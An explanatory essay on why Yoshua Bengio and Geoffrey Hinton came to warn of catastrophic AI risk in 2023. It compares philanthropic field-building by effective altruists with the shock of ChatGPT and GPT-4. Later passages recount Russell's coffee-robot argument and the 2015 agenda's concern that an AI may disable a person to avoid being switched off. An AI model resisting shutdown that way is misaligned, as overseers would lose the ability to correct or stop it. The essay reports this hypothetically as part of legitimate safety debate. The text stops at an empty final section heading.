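# Why Senior AI Academics Came to Fear Catastrophe in 2023: Philanthropy or More Capable Models

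## What changed in 2023, and what is in dispute?

In the spring of 2023 Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the founders of modern artificial intelligence, began to warn that the technology they had helped build might lead to catastrophe. By the end of May both had signed a statement that put AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a threat to human survival. Observers disagree about why the two men changed their minds. Some credit years of grants, conferences and personal contact, much of it funded by a philanthropic movement called effective altruism. Others credit the abilities the two men saw in ChatGPT and its successors.

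Catastrophic-risk concern is the view that advanced AI might cause harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. It is narrower than worry about AI in general. O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *A wave of A.I. luminaries are sending out grim warnings*, that Bengio had spoken for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. A person can hold all these worries without thinking that humanity might lose control of its machines.

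### The two men

Both work on deep learning, in which programmers supply examples of a task rather than instructions for doing it. A neural network, made of simple connected units in many layers, then adjusts the strength of its connections until it does the task well.

*Neural Net Worth*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that neural networks were in disrepute when Hinton began graduate work at Edinburgh in 1972. He kept working on them, and in 1986 he, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that a network can form its own internal representations of data through backpropagation, a procedure that traces the network's errors back through its layers and corrects the connections. In 2012 he and two students nearly halved the error rate in a prominent image-recognition contest. Google bought their company for $44 million, and Hinton went to work for Google.

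Bengio stayed in academia. He is a professor at the University of Montreal and founded Mila, a research institute that by 2019 was the world's largest academic centre for deep learning. In the early 2000s he trained neural networks to predict the next word in a text, which is also the basic training task of the language models behind ChatGPT.

The Association for Computing Machinery gave Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio its 2018 Turing Award, together with Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook (ACM, 2019). People in the field often call the award the Nobel Prize of computing. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics*, 2024), but that came too late to explain the attention he got in 2023.

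Prizes only partly explain why outsiders listened. In an online discussion titled *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), one commenter said that Hinton has deep technical knowledge, is very smart, seems otherwise sane, and has no obvious personal stake in making people worry. The commenter took this as evidence that the worry is not silly, which is weaker than evidence that it is correct. That caution seems right, since being good at building neural networks doesn't make someone good at forecasting their effects on society. The dispute over causes matters to the point about personal stake, because outsiders would have some reason to discount the opinion if an advocacy movement had cultivated it.

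### From ChatGPT to the extinction statement

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research release". According to Time, Bengio had what he called a "visceral" reaction to it and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company said that GPT-4 differed only subtly from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, in casual conversation, but that the gap showed on harder tasks. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 scored among the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored among the bottom 10%. Results like these can produce a capability shock, a sudden upward revision of what a person thinks AI can do.

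The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May, with Bengio's listed first among the prominent names. He signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Its questions covered propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation, so signing it does not by itself establish concern about catastrophic risk. As late as 3 May, Bengio told the Associated Press that his main concern was misuse, such as cyber attacks, disinformation and the destabilising of democracies.

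Hinton did not sign the letter, or a second one that 19 current and former leaders of an academic society for AI published a few days later. On 1 May the New York Times reported that he had resigned from Google (Metz, 2023, *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*). Two days later he told a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he was "sounding the alarm" (Brown, *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*).

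Hinton and Bengio both signed a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", which the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released on 30 May (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The press release described Hinton and Bengio as the two most cited computer scientists, and noted that leaders from Meta, LeCun's employer, had not signed.

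### Effective altruism and Open Philanthropy

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and then fund or carry them out. Its own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, starts from the claim that some charities help 100 or even 1,000 times as many people as others do with the same resources. If so, the choice of cause matters enormously. The movement's causes have included malaria nets, farm animal welfare and the risks of AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls going to an EA conference in 2015 thinking of the movement mainly as people who took high-paying jobs to give to global health charities, and being only vaguely aware that some of them worried about AI.

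Open Philanthropy is the movement's largest funder of AI safety. It began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reported giving more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Matthews now works there, which is relevant to the essay.

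Open Philanthropy has worked on AI safety since 2015. In 2016 it estimated at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the Industrial Revolution would arrive by 2036. Berger and Oehlsen, two of its leaders, write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that nobody then knew which policies would help and which would backfire. The organisation therefore paid for academic research, new institutions and the training of specialists, and it funded many people who disagreed with one another about the risks. This kind of spending, meant to draw researchers into a subject and make it respectable, is called field-building. Berger and Oehlsen cite the fact that Hinton and Bengio have "pivoted" toward safety as one of several signs that the field has changed since 2015, but they do not say that Open Philanthropy caused this.

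### What it means to make a difference

Effective altruists' standard for such claims is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without a given cause. *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good*, careers advice from the effective altruist organization 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a bystander who pushes paramedics aside and performs CPR. The patient survives, but with a damaged spine. The paramedics would have saved the patient without the injury, so the bystander's counterfactual impact is the injury.

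The comparison has to account for what others would have done. If one funder had stayed out of AI safety, another might have paid for some of the same meetings, in which case the loss would have been smaller than the grants suggest. Timing also matters, because if Hinton or Bengio would have reached the same view a year later anyway, whatever brought the change forward sped it up by a year.

Causes also combine, which is the harder complication. A post on the movement's online forum, *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, gives the example of Victoria, who learns of effective altruism from one organisation, finds good animal charities through another, and donates $1 million to them. Without any one of the three, the donation would not happen. Each therefore has a counterfactual impact of $1 million, but together they produced $1 million, not $3 million. The separate figures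 cannot simply be added, because each measures what would be lost by removing a different participant.

The same reasoning applies to a scientist's change of mind, *x*. Suppose it has two possible causes, the capability shock and prior exposure. Prior exposure means contact with the arguments for AI risk before the shock, through people, books, meetings or grants.

| If in fact... | Result without prior exposure | Result without the shock | Impact of prior exposure | Impact of the shock |
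|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the shock mattered | *x* | 0 | 0 | *x* |
| only prior exposure mattered | 0 | *x* | *x* | 0 |
| both were needed | 0 | 0 | *x* | *x* |
| either was enough | *x* | *x* | 0 | 0 |

If philanthropy and more capable models were both needed, supporters of either can truthfully say that nothing would have happened without it. If either was enough, taking away just one would have changed nothing, even though the two together made a difference. A commenter on the forum post preferred the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could arrive. It gives half of *x* to each in both cases. That may be a fair way to divide credit, but it hides whether the money changed the outcome, which a funder needs to know.

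### Four things that "conversion" runs together

The two men's "conversion" could refer to at least four separate changes: learning the argument that AI might be catastrophic, coming to believe that the risk is real and near, saying so in public, and changing one's research in response.

Larger models changed Hinton's view of the risk, but the public heard about it only when he resigned, partly because of his age. He had long known that AI might be dangerous in principle. When people asked how he could work on it, he used to paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer about going ahead with whatever is "technically sweet". But he expected AI to take a long time to match or exceed human ability. AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* (2023) reports that he said of the existential risk, "I used to think it was way off." By Metz's account, his view of the models changed in 2022, when Google and OpenAI were building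 systems on much larger amounts of data. He still signed neither letter in the spring of 2023, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

A researcher's work can change later than their public statements. In late August 2023, five months after he first spoke out, Bengio intended to shift his research toward technical safety but had not yet started.

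Philanthropy could have acted at any of these points, by different means. A book or workshop can introduce someone to an argument, a grant can make it easier to change fields, and an organised statement can help people who are already worried to speak out. That last aim is the stated purpose of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which notes that voicing concern about the most severe risks "can be difficult" and was kept short to help overcome this.

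### The rival explanations

Four accounts of what happened are in circulation.

- The models did it. Bengio and Hinton saw systems do what they had thought was decades off, and drew the conclusion for themselves. Hinton's own words, "I have suddenly switched my views", which Fortune (2023) quotes from an interview with MIT Technology Review, are the shortest statement of this position.
- Earlier contacts did it. Years of conversations, books and meetings had already made the case for catastrophic risk, and the models supplied the occasion for saying so.
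- Both were needed. Without the models the argument would have stayed remote, and without the argument the models would have been impressive but not frightening.
- Money manufactured the alarm. On this view wealthy donors built a movement to spread fear of AI, and the prominence of the warnings reflects their spending more than the evidence. The Logic's *Doom Inc*, a Canadian news report on the funding, presents "the well-funded global movement that wants you to fear AI". Bengio answered its questions by email; Hinton and Open Philanthropy did not respond.

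Some of these explanations are compatible. More capable models might explain what the two men came to believe, while money explains how widely their views spread.

For critics of the alarm, the answer bears on whether Hinton and Bengio examined the evidence independently or absorbed one movement's conclusions. One critic, Aidan Gomez, who co-invented the transformer (the network design behind ChatGPT) and runs an AI company in which Hinton has invested, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction harms practical policy work. Bengio told Time that he and Hinton reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". If so, they were independent of each other, but both could still have listened to the same advocates. Even if they did, an argument that somebody paid to spread may be correct.

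In a 2026 forum discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot*, one participant conceded that the AI safety community had been right about the pace of progress, but called it "a different debate" whether the community had changed much about the risk. That question has practical consequences for funders. If scientists change their minds only when models improve, money spent persuading them is largely wasted and would do more good in research or policy. If better models change scientists' minds only when they have already been exposed to the arguments, funders have to spend the money years beforehand, when it will appear to be achieving nothing.

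## How had funders and safety advocates tried to reach senior academics before ChatGPT?

Safety advocates had been courting leading AI researchers for almost eight years when ChatGPT appeared. They invited researchers to private conferences, asked them to sign letters, paid for their research and their students, and promoted books that made the case for concern. Only some of these advocates were effective altruists, and Elon Musk provided most of the money for the first research grants.

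### Puerto Rico and the 2015 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a donor to groups that study existential risk, paid for the meeting, according to CRASSH, a research centre at Cambridge. The organisers wanted people who build AI to talk frankly with experts in economics, law and ethics, so they kept the press out and did not let anyone share a speaker's remarks without permission, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI conference* (2015). Under these rules, a professor could listen to the case for catastrophe, or admit to finding it plausible, without the press reporting it.

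The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists 77 participants. They include Musk, the three founders of DeepMind, and Thomas Dietterich, president of the main American society for AI research. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), also attended, as did Howie Lempel, who was investigating catastrophic risks for Open Philanthropy. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are not on the list, but Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's former student and business partner, is.

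About a week later the institute published an open letter. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) announced on 11 January that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, and the number later passed 8,000. This time all three deep learning pioneers took part. The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) lists LeCun, Hinton and Bengio among the prominent signers.

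Signing the letter committed them to little. It calls the potential benefits of AI "huge" and recommends more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, which it explains as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document gives examples of suitable research, in fields from computer security to law. The letter itself mentions neither extinction nor superintelligence, and its strongest word for what might go wrong is "pitfalls". Someone who worried only about unemployment or unreliable self-driving cars could have signed it. The signatures are therefore not evidence that Hinton feared a catastrophe in 2015 or that LeCun later changed his mind. At most, they show that the three men were willing to appear on the same list as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

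On 15 January 2015, Musk pledged $10 million to the institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and cited the letter as a reason. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), adding that he agreed with them. In this case, the scientists' support came before the money and helped attract it.

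### The first research grants

The institute used Musk's pledge to invite research proposals, and nearly 300 teams and individuals applied. In July 2015 it announced awards of about $7 million to 37 teams, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Musk provided about $6 million of this, or roughly five-sixths. Open Philanthropy, the main effective altruist funder, added $1,186,000 after its staff read the applications and concluded that good ones would otherwise go unfunded.

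Some of the winning teams worked on AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Others studied how AI could explain its decisions, how to keep weapons under human control, or how automation would affect the economy. Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first set of grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. It wanted academics to feel that applying had been worth their time, because a talented applicant whose rejection was handled badly might never return to the subject. It also would not have taken part unless a panel of experts, rather than non-technical staff, chose the winners.

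Some of the grants' terms worked against this aim. They were the first serious money for academic safety research, but they allowed only 15% for universities' overhead costs, and finalists learned that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing, and some strong proposals from leading institutions disappeared between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that this partly explained why deep learning, the field in which Hinton, Bengio and LeCun worked, was "somewhat under-represented" among the winners.

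Open Philanthropy also thought it fairly likely that some winners would have found money elsewhere. The funding therefore led to less additional research than the list of 37 projects suggests, though some applicants may not have thought about safety at all without the invitation.

### Asilomar, 2017

Two of the three men, Bengio and LeCun, attended the institute's second conference, at Asilomar in California in January 2017. The programme in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists a talk by Bengio on the first morning and one by LeCun the next day, followed by a panel on human-level AI with both of them. That afternoon's session was titled "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?", and its speakers included Bostrom and Tallinn. Hinton is not on the programme or among the named attendees. The sponsors included Musk, Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

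Two days of workshops before the conference let the 2015 grant winners present their work. Percy Liang of Stanford and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, both established computer scientists, spoke about controlling AI systems and handling uncertainty. Yudkowsky also took part, on a panel about what could go wrong with human-level AI. Mainstream academics had rarely had a reason to spend two days discussing technical problems with people who expected AI to be catastrophic by default.

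The conference also produced a list of principles. The organisers had condensed views from existing reports into a draft and surveyed the attendees about it. Small groups then reviewed the revised list at Asilomar, according to the Future of Life Institute. The final version, the institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), has 23 principles, most of them on matters such as privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons.

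The last five principles go further than the 2015 letter. Principle 21 mentions "catastrophic or existential risks" and calls for planning "commensurate with their expected impact". Under principle 19, people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since nobody agrees on them. Both are cautious enough for a sceptic to accept. A sceptic who thinks the expected impact of existential risk from AI is close to zero can endorse principle 21 and conclude that almost no planning is needed.

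Bengio signed the Asilomar principles. In *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (Conn, 2017), he said that he thought a collective statement was important, although he had not agreed with all the wording. He objected, for example, to the demand that the values of AI systems be "assured" to match human ones, and would have preferred a promise to do one's best. He agreed that he had thought less about AI safety before the conference, and said that the people working on it were "not a community I really knew before". The discussions left "a strong impression" on him, particularly a technical talk by Stuart Russell. The conference got him interested in AI safety but did not make him afraid of losing control of AI. Among the dangers he ranked highest was that people would use AI irresponsibly or for personal gain, which is close to what he was still telling the Associated Press in May 2023.

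### Why Open Philanthropy wanted professors

Open Philanthropy set out its own plans in 2016. Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, observed that most of the organisations working on AI risk had ties to effective altruism and that few of their staff had much experience in mainstream AI research. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he wanted leading researchers to "play leading roles" in thinking about the risks, but saw little in their field's culture or institutions to encourage this. Money could provide some of that encouragement, and Karnofsky thought philanthropy was especially good at giving a young field slow, steady support.

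Funders wanted to reach professors partly because professors could do safety research. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy (2016) gave $5,555,550 for a centre under Russell at Berkeley. It expected the grant to give people who already cared about safety more time to work on it and to improve their work. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would establish safety as a normal part of machine learning, so that interested researchers would have a place to work on it and less need to justify their interest.

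Funding senior academics was also a way to reach students. In a 2017 talk to effective altruists, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey, who ran the AI programme, said that a field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet, and that each is hard to get without the others. He said that most support for students had so far gone through their professors, and mentioned "big grants" to Russell's group and to Bengio's institute in Montreal (Dewey, 2017).

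Dewey called the approach "relationship-based". Open Philanthropy's interests were unusual and hard to convey in writing, so its staff spent a lot of time talking with professors and their students about what to work on. It gave some professors planning grants, partly to allow time for these conversations. Because professors who took grants also got to know people whose job was to think about catastrophic risk, the effect of the money is hard to separate from the effect of the arguments.

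Around 2018, Open Philanthropy also began to support doctoral students directly. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021) reports that 397 people applied for that year's awards and four received them, at a cost of about $1 million over five years. The awards from 2019 to 2022 came to about $7.5 million for more than 30 students. Applicants had to show an interest in the long-term, large-scale effects of AI, but fellows had wide freedom. One 2021 fellow wanted to make AI systems more trustworthy and better aligned with human values, while another hoped to use advances in AI to speed up the development of technology. Not all the fellows were safety researchers, and there is even less reason to assume that they all feared catastrophe.

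The funder also did not say that it wanted to spread fear. Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. He thought a globally catastrophic accident was fairly unlikely, but important enough to work on because of the stakes. He worried that drawing attention to the danger would lead to exaggerated press coverage and premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed regulation would then turn against the whole subject. The funder's spending on academics fits what he wrote, which matters because a funder that planned to frighten people would probably not say so publicly. Open Philanthropy put millions into research and students, and paid less than $78,000 to publicise two books on AI risk.

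### Russell was worried before he was funded

Stuart Russell was the most senior academic ally these funders had. He co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook that taught much of the field. In May 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in The Independent that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last. He attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, signed the open letter, and won one of the research grants announced that July.

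Russell voiced his concern publicly more than a year before his first grant from the Future of Life Institute and more than two years before Open Philanthropy's grant to Berkeley, so the money can't explain why he became worried. Open Philanthropy gave his existing concern as a reason to support him, writing in 2016 that he appeared more focused on reducing the risks than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority that it knew of. Contact with safety advocates is harder to rule out as a cause, because his co-author Tegmark was a founder of the Future of Life Institute.

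Grants may still have made Russell more influential. A centre gave him colleagues and students, and he was already speaking out more; Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, called him "an increasingly strong advocate" for safety research. In his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, he argues that the usual way of building AI, which is to give a machine a fixed objective to pursue, becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, and a capable machine will pursue what they wrote down. A machine told to cure a disease quickly might experiment on people if nobody had told it not to. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from how people behave.

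This was a good way to reach other AI researchers because anyone who has trained a machine learning system is familiar with the problem of getting an objective wrong. Russell's argument didn't require machines to be conscious or malevolent. He also answered common objections from colleagues, such as the claim that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine, and gave them a research problem to work on. Bengio was among the book's readers.

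Open Philanthropy paid the publicity firm Press Shop $17,000 to promote the book, but Good Ventures' *Press Shop* (2020) dates the award to January 2020, after publication. Open Philanthropy spent more, $60,859, on promoting Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem*, which it hoped would "generate interest in AI alignment among academics and others". Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Both sums are too small to explain why computer scientists took seriously an argument made by the author of their textbook.

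### The taboo

David Krueger, now a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, discovered deep learning through Hinton's online lectures in 2012 and went to Montreal to study under Bengio. He was already worried that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry. Instead, Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, "nobody was really thinking about it". For most of his time in the field, he said, the risk of extinction was taboo, and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it. He believes this delayed public discussion by years.

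Krueger was recalling events long afterwards, and he is not neutral, since he initiated the 2023 extinction statement. But others remember something similar. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares academics' attitude to people's suspicion of "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

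In early 2016 Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers it did not know well for a conversation, making a particular effort to find critics, and 25 agreed. Karnofsky reported fewer strong sceptics than he had expected. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the subject, and those with opinions were generally supportive. But a few prominent people whom the staff expected to be very sceptical declined to talk. The conversations were also confidential, so they show what researchers would say in private to a potential funder.

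These accounts are easier to reconcile if "taboo" covers two obstacles. Most academics had not thought about extinction, as Krueger says of Montreal, and an invitation or a book could prompt them to. Those who had thought about it might have kept quiet to protect their reputations, and seeing respected colleagues speak first would matter more to them. The 2015 letter helped only a little with this second obstacle, because it was so mild that people could sign it without revealing what they thought about extinction. Eight years later, the Center for AI Safety still felt the need to say that such concerns were difficult to voice.

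### What had changed by late 2022

The clearest result of these efforts was that Bengio, LeCun and Hinton had all encountered the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe before ChatGPT came out. Bengio had met the people who worked on AI safety and had taken a grant from their largest funder. LeCun had attended a conference with them. Hinton had attended neither meeting, but he had signed the 2015 letter and discussed the risks with Bostrom that year.

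Some research had also shifted towards safety. Russell had a safety research centre at Berkeley, and in 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a grant of nearly $12 million over five years, partly to train students, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* (2021). Dozens of grant winners and doctoral students had worked on related problems in safety. But five years after his institute received its grant, Bengio had not yet moved his own research to technical safety.

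The meetings also drew people who were running AI companies by 2023. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI and later led Anthropic, all attended Asilomar and signed the 2023 extinction statement. Amodei had also helped Open Philanthropy assess the 2015 grant applications. It is hard to say whether the meetings influenced them or whether they came because they were already concerned.

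Attending the conferences was a poor guide to which academics would later sign the extinction statement. LeCun signed the 2015 letter and spoke at Asilomar, but DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* noted that he did not sign the statement. Hinton signed it, though he had gone to neither conference.

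## Why did Yoshua Bengio change his mind?

By the time ChatGPT appeared, Yoshua Bengio had been hearing the case for catastrophic risk for about nine years without becoming alarmed. One of his students had argued it in his lab, Open Philanthropy had paid his group to work on AI safety, and he had read Stuart Russell's book before publication. About six months after ChatGPT's release, he signed the statement on extinction risk from AI.

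Bengio has explained the change many times, but nearly always in hindsight. Several documents from before ChatGPT help check his memory, including an email from 2015, an online comment from about 2016, a grant page from 2017, and a newspaper profile and a public debate from 2019. These documents deserve more trust than later recollections where the two conflict.

### A worried student, 2013 to 2016

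David Krueger joined Bengio's lab as a master's student in 2013, already afraid that AI could cause human extinction. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a memoir written more than a decade later, Krueger recalls keeping quiet at first. Then, over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. Krueger said, "I think it will eat the earth," and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

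The subject became harder to avoid in 2014, when Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out and the press took up its argument. Krueger thinks AI researchers engaged with it only because they felt they had to defend themselves in public. He remembers Bengio saying the concerns arose because "people read too much science fiction", and pointing out that whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't superintelligent. Bengio also went on Radio Canada to play down the worries. He sent the laboratory's mailing list the broadcast and an article criticising the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter, although he is listed among its signers.

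Krueger replied on the mailing list, and his memoir reproduces the message. He must have written it after mid-January 2015, because it mentions Elon Musk's $10 million. He told the laboratory that he agreed more with "the alarmists", and that the research agenda attached to the letter lacked urgency, probably on purpose, to win wider support. He then quoted a passage from the agenda about machines that resist being switched off. A system trying to complete a task has a reason to prevent anyone from stopping it, since it can't finish once it is off. Nobody yet knew how to build a capable machine that would reliably accept a shutdown.

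The discussion had 66 replies, 21 of them from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger does not reproduce Bengio's replies, so what Bengio argued is known only from memory. But the email shows that Bengio had seen the central technical argument that humans could lose control of AI almost eight years before ChatGPT.

Bengio gave some ground within about a year. In a comment on the forum post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, from about 2016, Krueger wrote that he had talked to Bengio about the issue several times and that "he has moved on this issue". The same discussion describes Bengio and Yann LeCun as believing that advanced AI was far from imminent, but approving of people who thought about long-term safety. In the second part of *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger similarly recalls Bengio going from something like "this is nonsense" to accepting that it was a valid concern that a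 few people should think about while everyone else dealt with more pressing problems. The two accounts agree, but both come from Krueger.

In autumn 2023, Bengio talked about Krueger with the journalist Garrison Lovely and said, "I didn't really pay too much attention to this" (Lovely, in *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*). He had thought that dangerous AI was too far away for anyone to do much about it, and that the benefits would come first. His eleven replies suggest that he paid enough attention to argue, but he did not change his plans.

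Philanthropy probably doesn't explain Krueger's influence. He went to Montreal because of his own worries, a year before the Future of Life Institute existed and about two years before Open Philanthropy began working on AI safety.

### The 2017 grant

In July 2017 Open Philanthropy announced a grant for AI safety research at Bengio's institute, and people tried to explain it in an online forum thread, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*. One commenter had met Bengio at a conference three years earlier and found him "pretty dismissive of the whole issue", and thought the Future of Life Institute's conference at Asilomar that January had changed his mind. Another had heard a rumour that Krueger was one of the main people pushing safety work at the institute. Someone replied that this was true, and that Krueger ran safety meetups there and had "played a significant role" in getting Bengio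 more interested.

These comments have the advantage of being written at the time, but they are second-hand and thinly sourced. The first relies on one old conversation and a guess about the conference, and the person who replied about Krueger did not explain how they knew. Krueger's comment from about 2016 also places part of the shift before Asilomar. The commenters were explaining a modest change, as Bengio had become willing to do safety research but was not yet afraid of where AI was heading.

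Open Philanthropy's grant was for $2.4 million over four years, with $1.6 million going to Bengio and his co-investigators at the Université de Montréal and the rest to two professors at McGill. Bengio said that he could productively spend $400,000 a year on safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him that amount. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) describes the institute as "already fairly well-funded" and only somewhat able to use more money. The institute therefore did not need to adopt a funder's opinions to keep paying its students.

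Open Philanthropy wanted to reach Bengio's students. Its advisers told it that many of the most talented machine learning researchers passed through his group before moving to other universities or companies, so an interest in safety could spread from there. It let Bengio choose his own projects, and hoped his students would talk to its advisers and other grantees about which research was most useful.

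Open Philanthropy also reported "significant overlap between his perspective on AI safety and ours", so Bengio held at least some of these views before he received any of its money. He could have shared them without expecting a catastrophe, because Open Philanthropy itself did not expect one.

Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers had reservations about parts of Bengio's research plan. Open Philanthropy was not very concerned, since it expected researchers in a new field to disagree. It planned to visit Montreal for several days, and to speak with Bengio after six months and then every year. If the grant influenced his opinions, it probably did so more through these conversations than through the money itself.

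Open Philanthropy intended to decide in 2020 whether to renew Bengio's funding. It would probably renew if the research was going well and the two sides better understood each other's views on why the work was valuable, and would probably stop if he was spending half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising.

There is no sign of a renewal around that time. Open Philanthropy's grants database lists only one other award under the institute's old name, a $237,931 grant made in November 2021 for research on whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration (*Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*). Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* lists a companion grant of $210,552 for the same subject two months earlier. Open Philanthropy's $2 million grant for safety research (*Mila — AI Safety Research*)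 came after Bengio had changed his mind, too late to have been a cause.

The database gives no reason for the gap. Open Philanthropy may have disliked the research, or Bengio may not have asked for more funding. But better mutual understanding was one of the conditions for renewal, so if the grant had been steadily drawing him towards the funder's view of the risks, it would probably have been renewed.

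### What he believed in 2019

The New York Times profiled Bengio in March 2019, twenty months into the grant (*He Helped Create A.I. Now, He Worries About ‘Killer Robots.’* (2019)). He was worried about autonomous weapons and wanted a treaty to ban them, but dismissed the "Terminator scenario", in which a machine with human emotions turns on its creator. He said that people who imagined this were projecting their own psychology into machines, and called it "ridiculous" (reprinted as Gulf News' *He helped create AI. Now he fears killer robots*).

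This is less dismissive than it sounds, because Russell's argument doesn't depend on a malevolent machine. Bengio could reject the film and still accept the argument, and he did roughly that later that year.

Bengio read and evaluated a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible* in 2019. He told Lovely that if someone had asked him ten years before their interview, or "even maybe five", whether AI smarter than people would be dangerous, he might have answered, "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". Five years before the interview was 2018, a year into the safety grant. The book made him see that "the problem is not so easy".

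Russell's argument did not make Bengio think he should stop his AI research. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay from summer 2023, he recalls understanding the argument intellectually without digesting what it meant for him and his career. He still believed that AI research was good for society on balance, with adjustments such as rules against discrimination. He thought existential risk deserved attention but would become relevant only in the distant future. He also assumed that human-level AI would work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety measures in advance. Even a person who accepted Russell's argument could therefore think it reasonable to wait.

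Readers can compare Bengio's memory of his views in 2019 with what he wrote that autumn. LeCun had posted an article, written with the neuroscientist Tony Zador, arguing that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. Russell objected, and Bengio joined the exchange. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces it.

Russell's example was a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. Suppose the reward is 1, and the probability that a person switches the robot off before it delivers the coffee is *p*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it can disable the person without losing any reward, doing so raises its expected reward to 1. A robot that maximises its expected reward will therefore disable the person whenever *p* is above zero, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct. LeCun replied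 that nobody would be stupid enough to build such a machine without safeguards.

Bengio took a position between the two. When asked, in effect, whether people could give machines the right goals, he wrote that "it's not clear we can for sure", but that it seemed reasonable to think they would manage it in the future. He liked Russell's proposal to make machines uncertain about what people want, and he called for more research. He did not rule out that machines could become clever enough to foil human attempts to set their objectives, "although probably not in the near future", and in a later reply he wrote that such machines were "not for tomorrow".

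In the same debate he asked what would happen if the technical problem were solved but one greedy or careless person ignored the solution. Four years later he misremembered the timing of this worry and told Lovely he had realised it "more recently". But the debate supports the main part of his later account, that in 2019 he took the control problem seriously and thought there was plenty of time to solve it.

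### Winter and spring 2023

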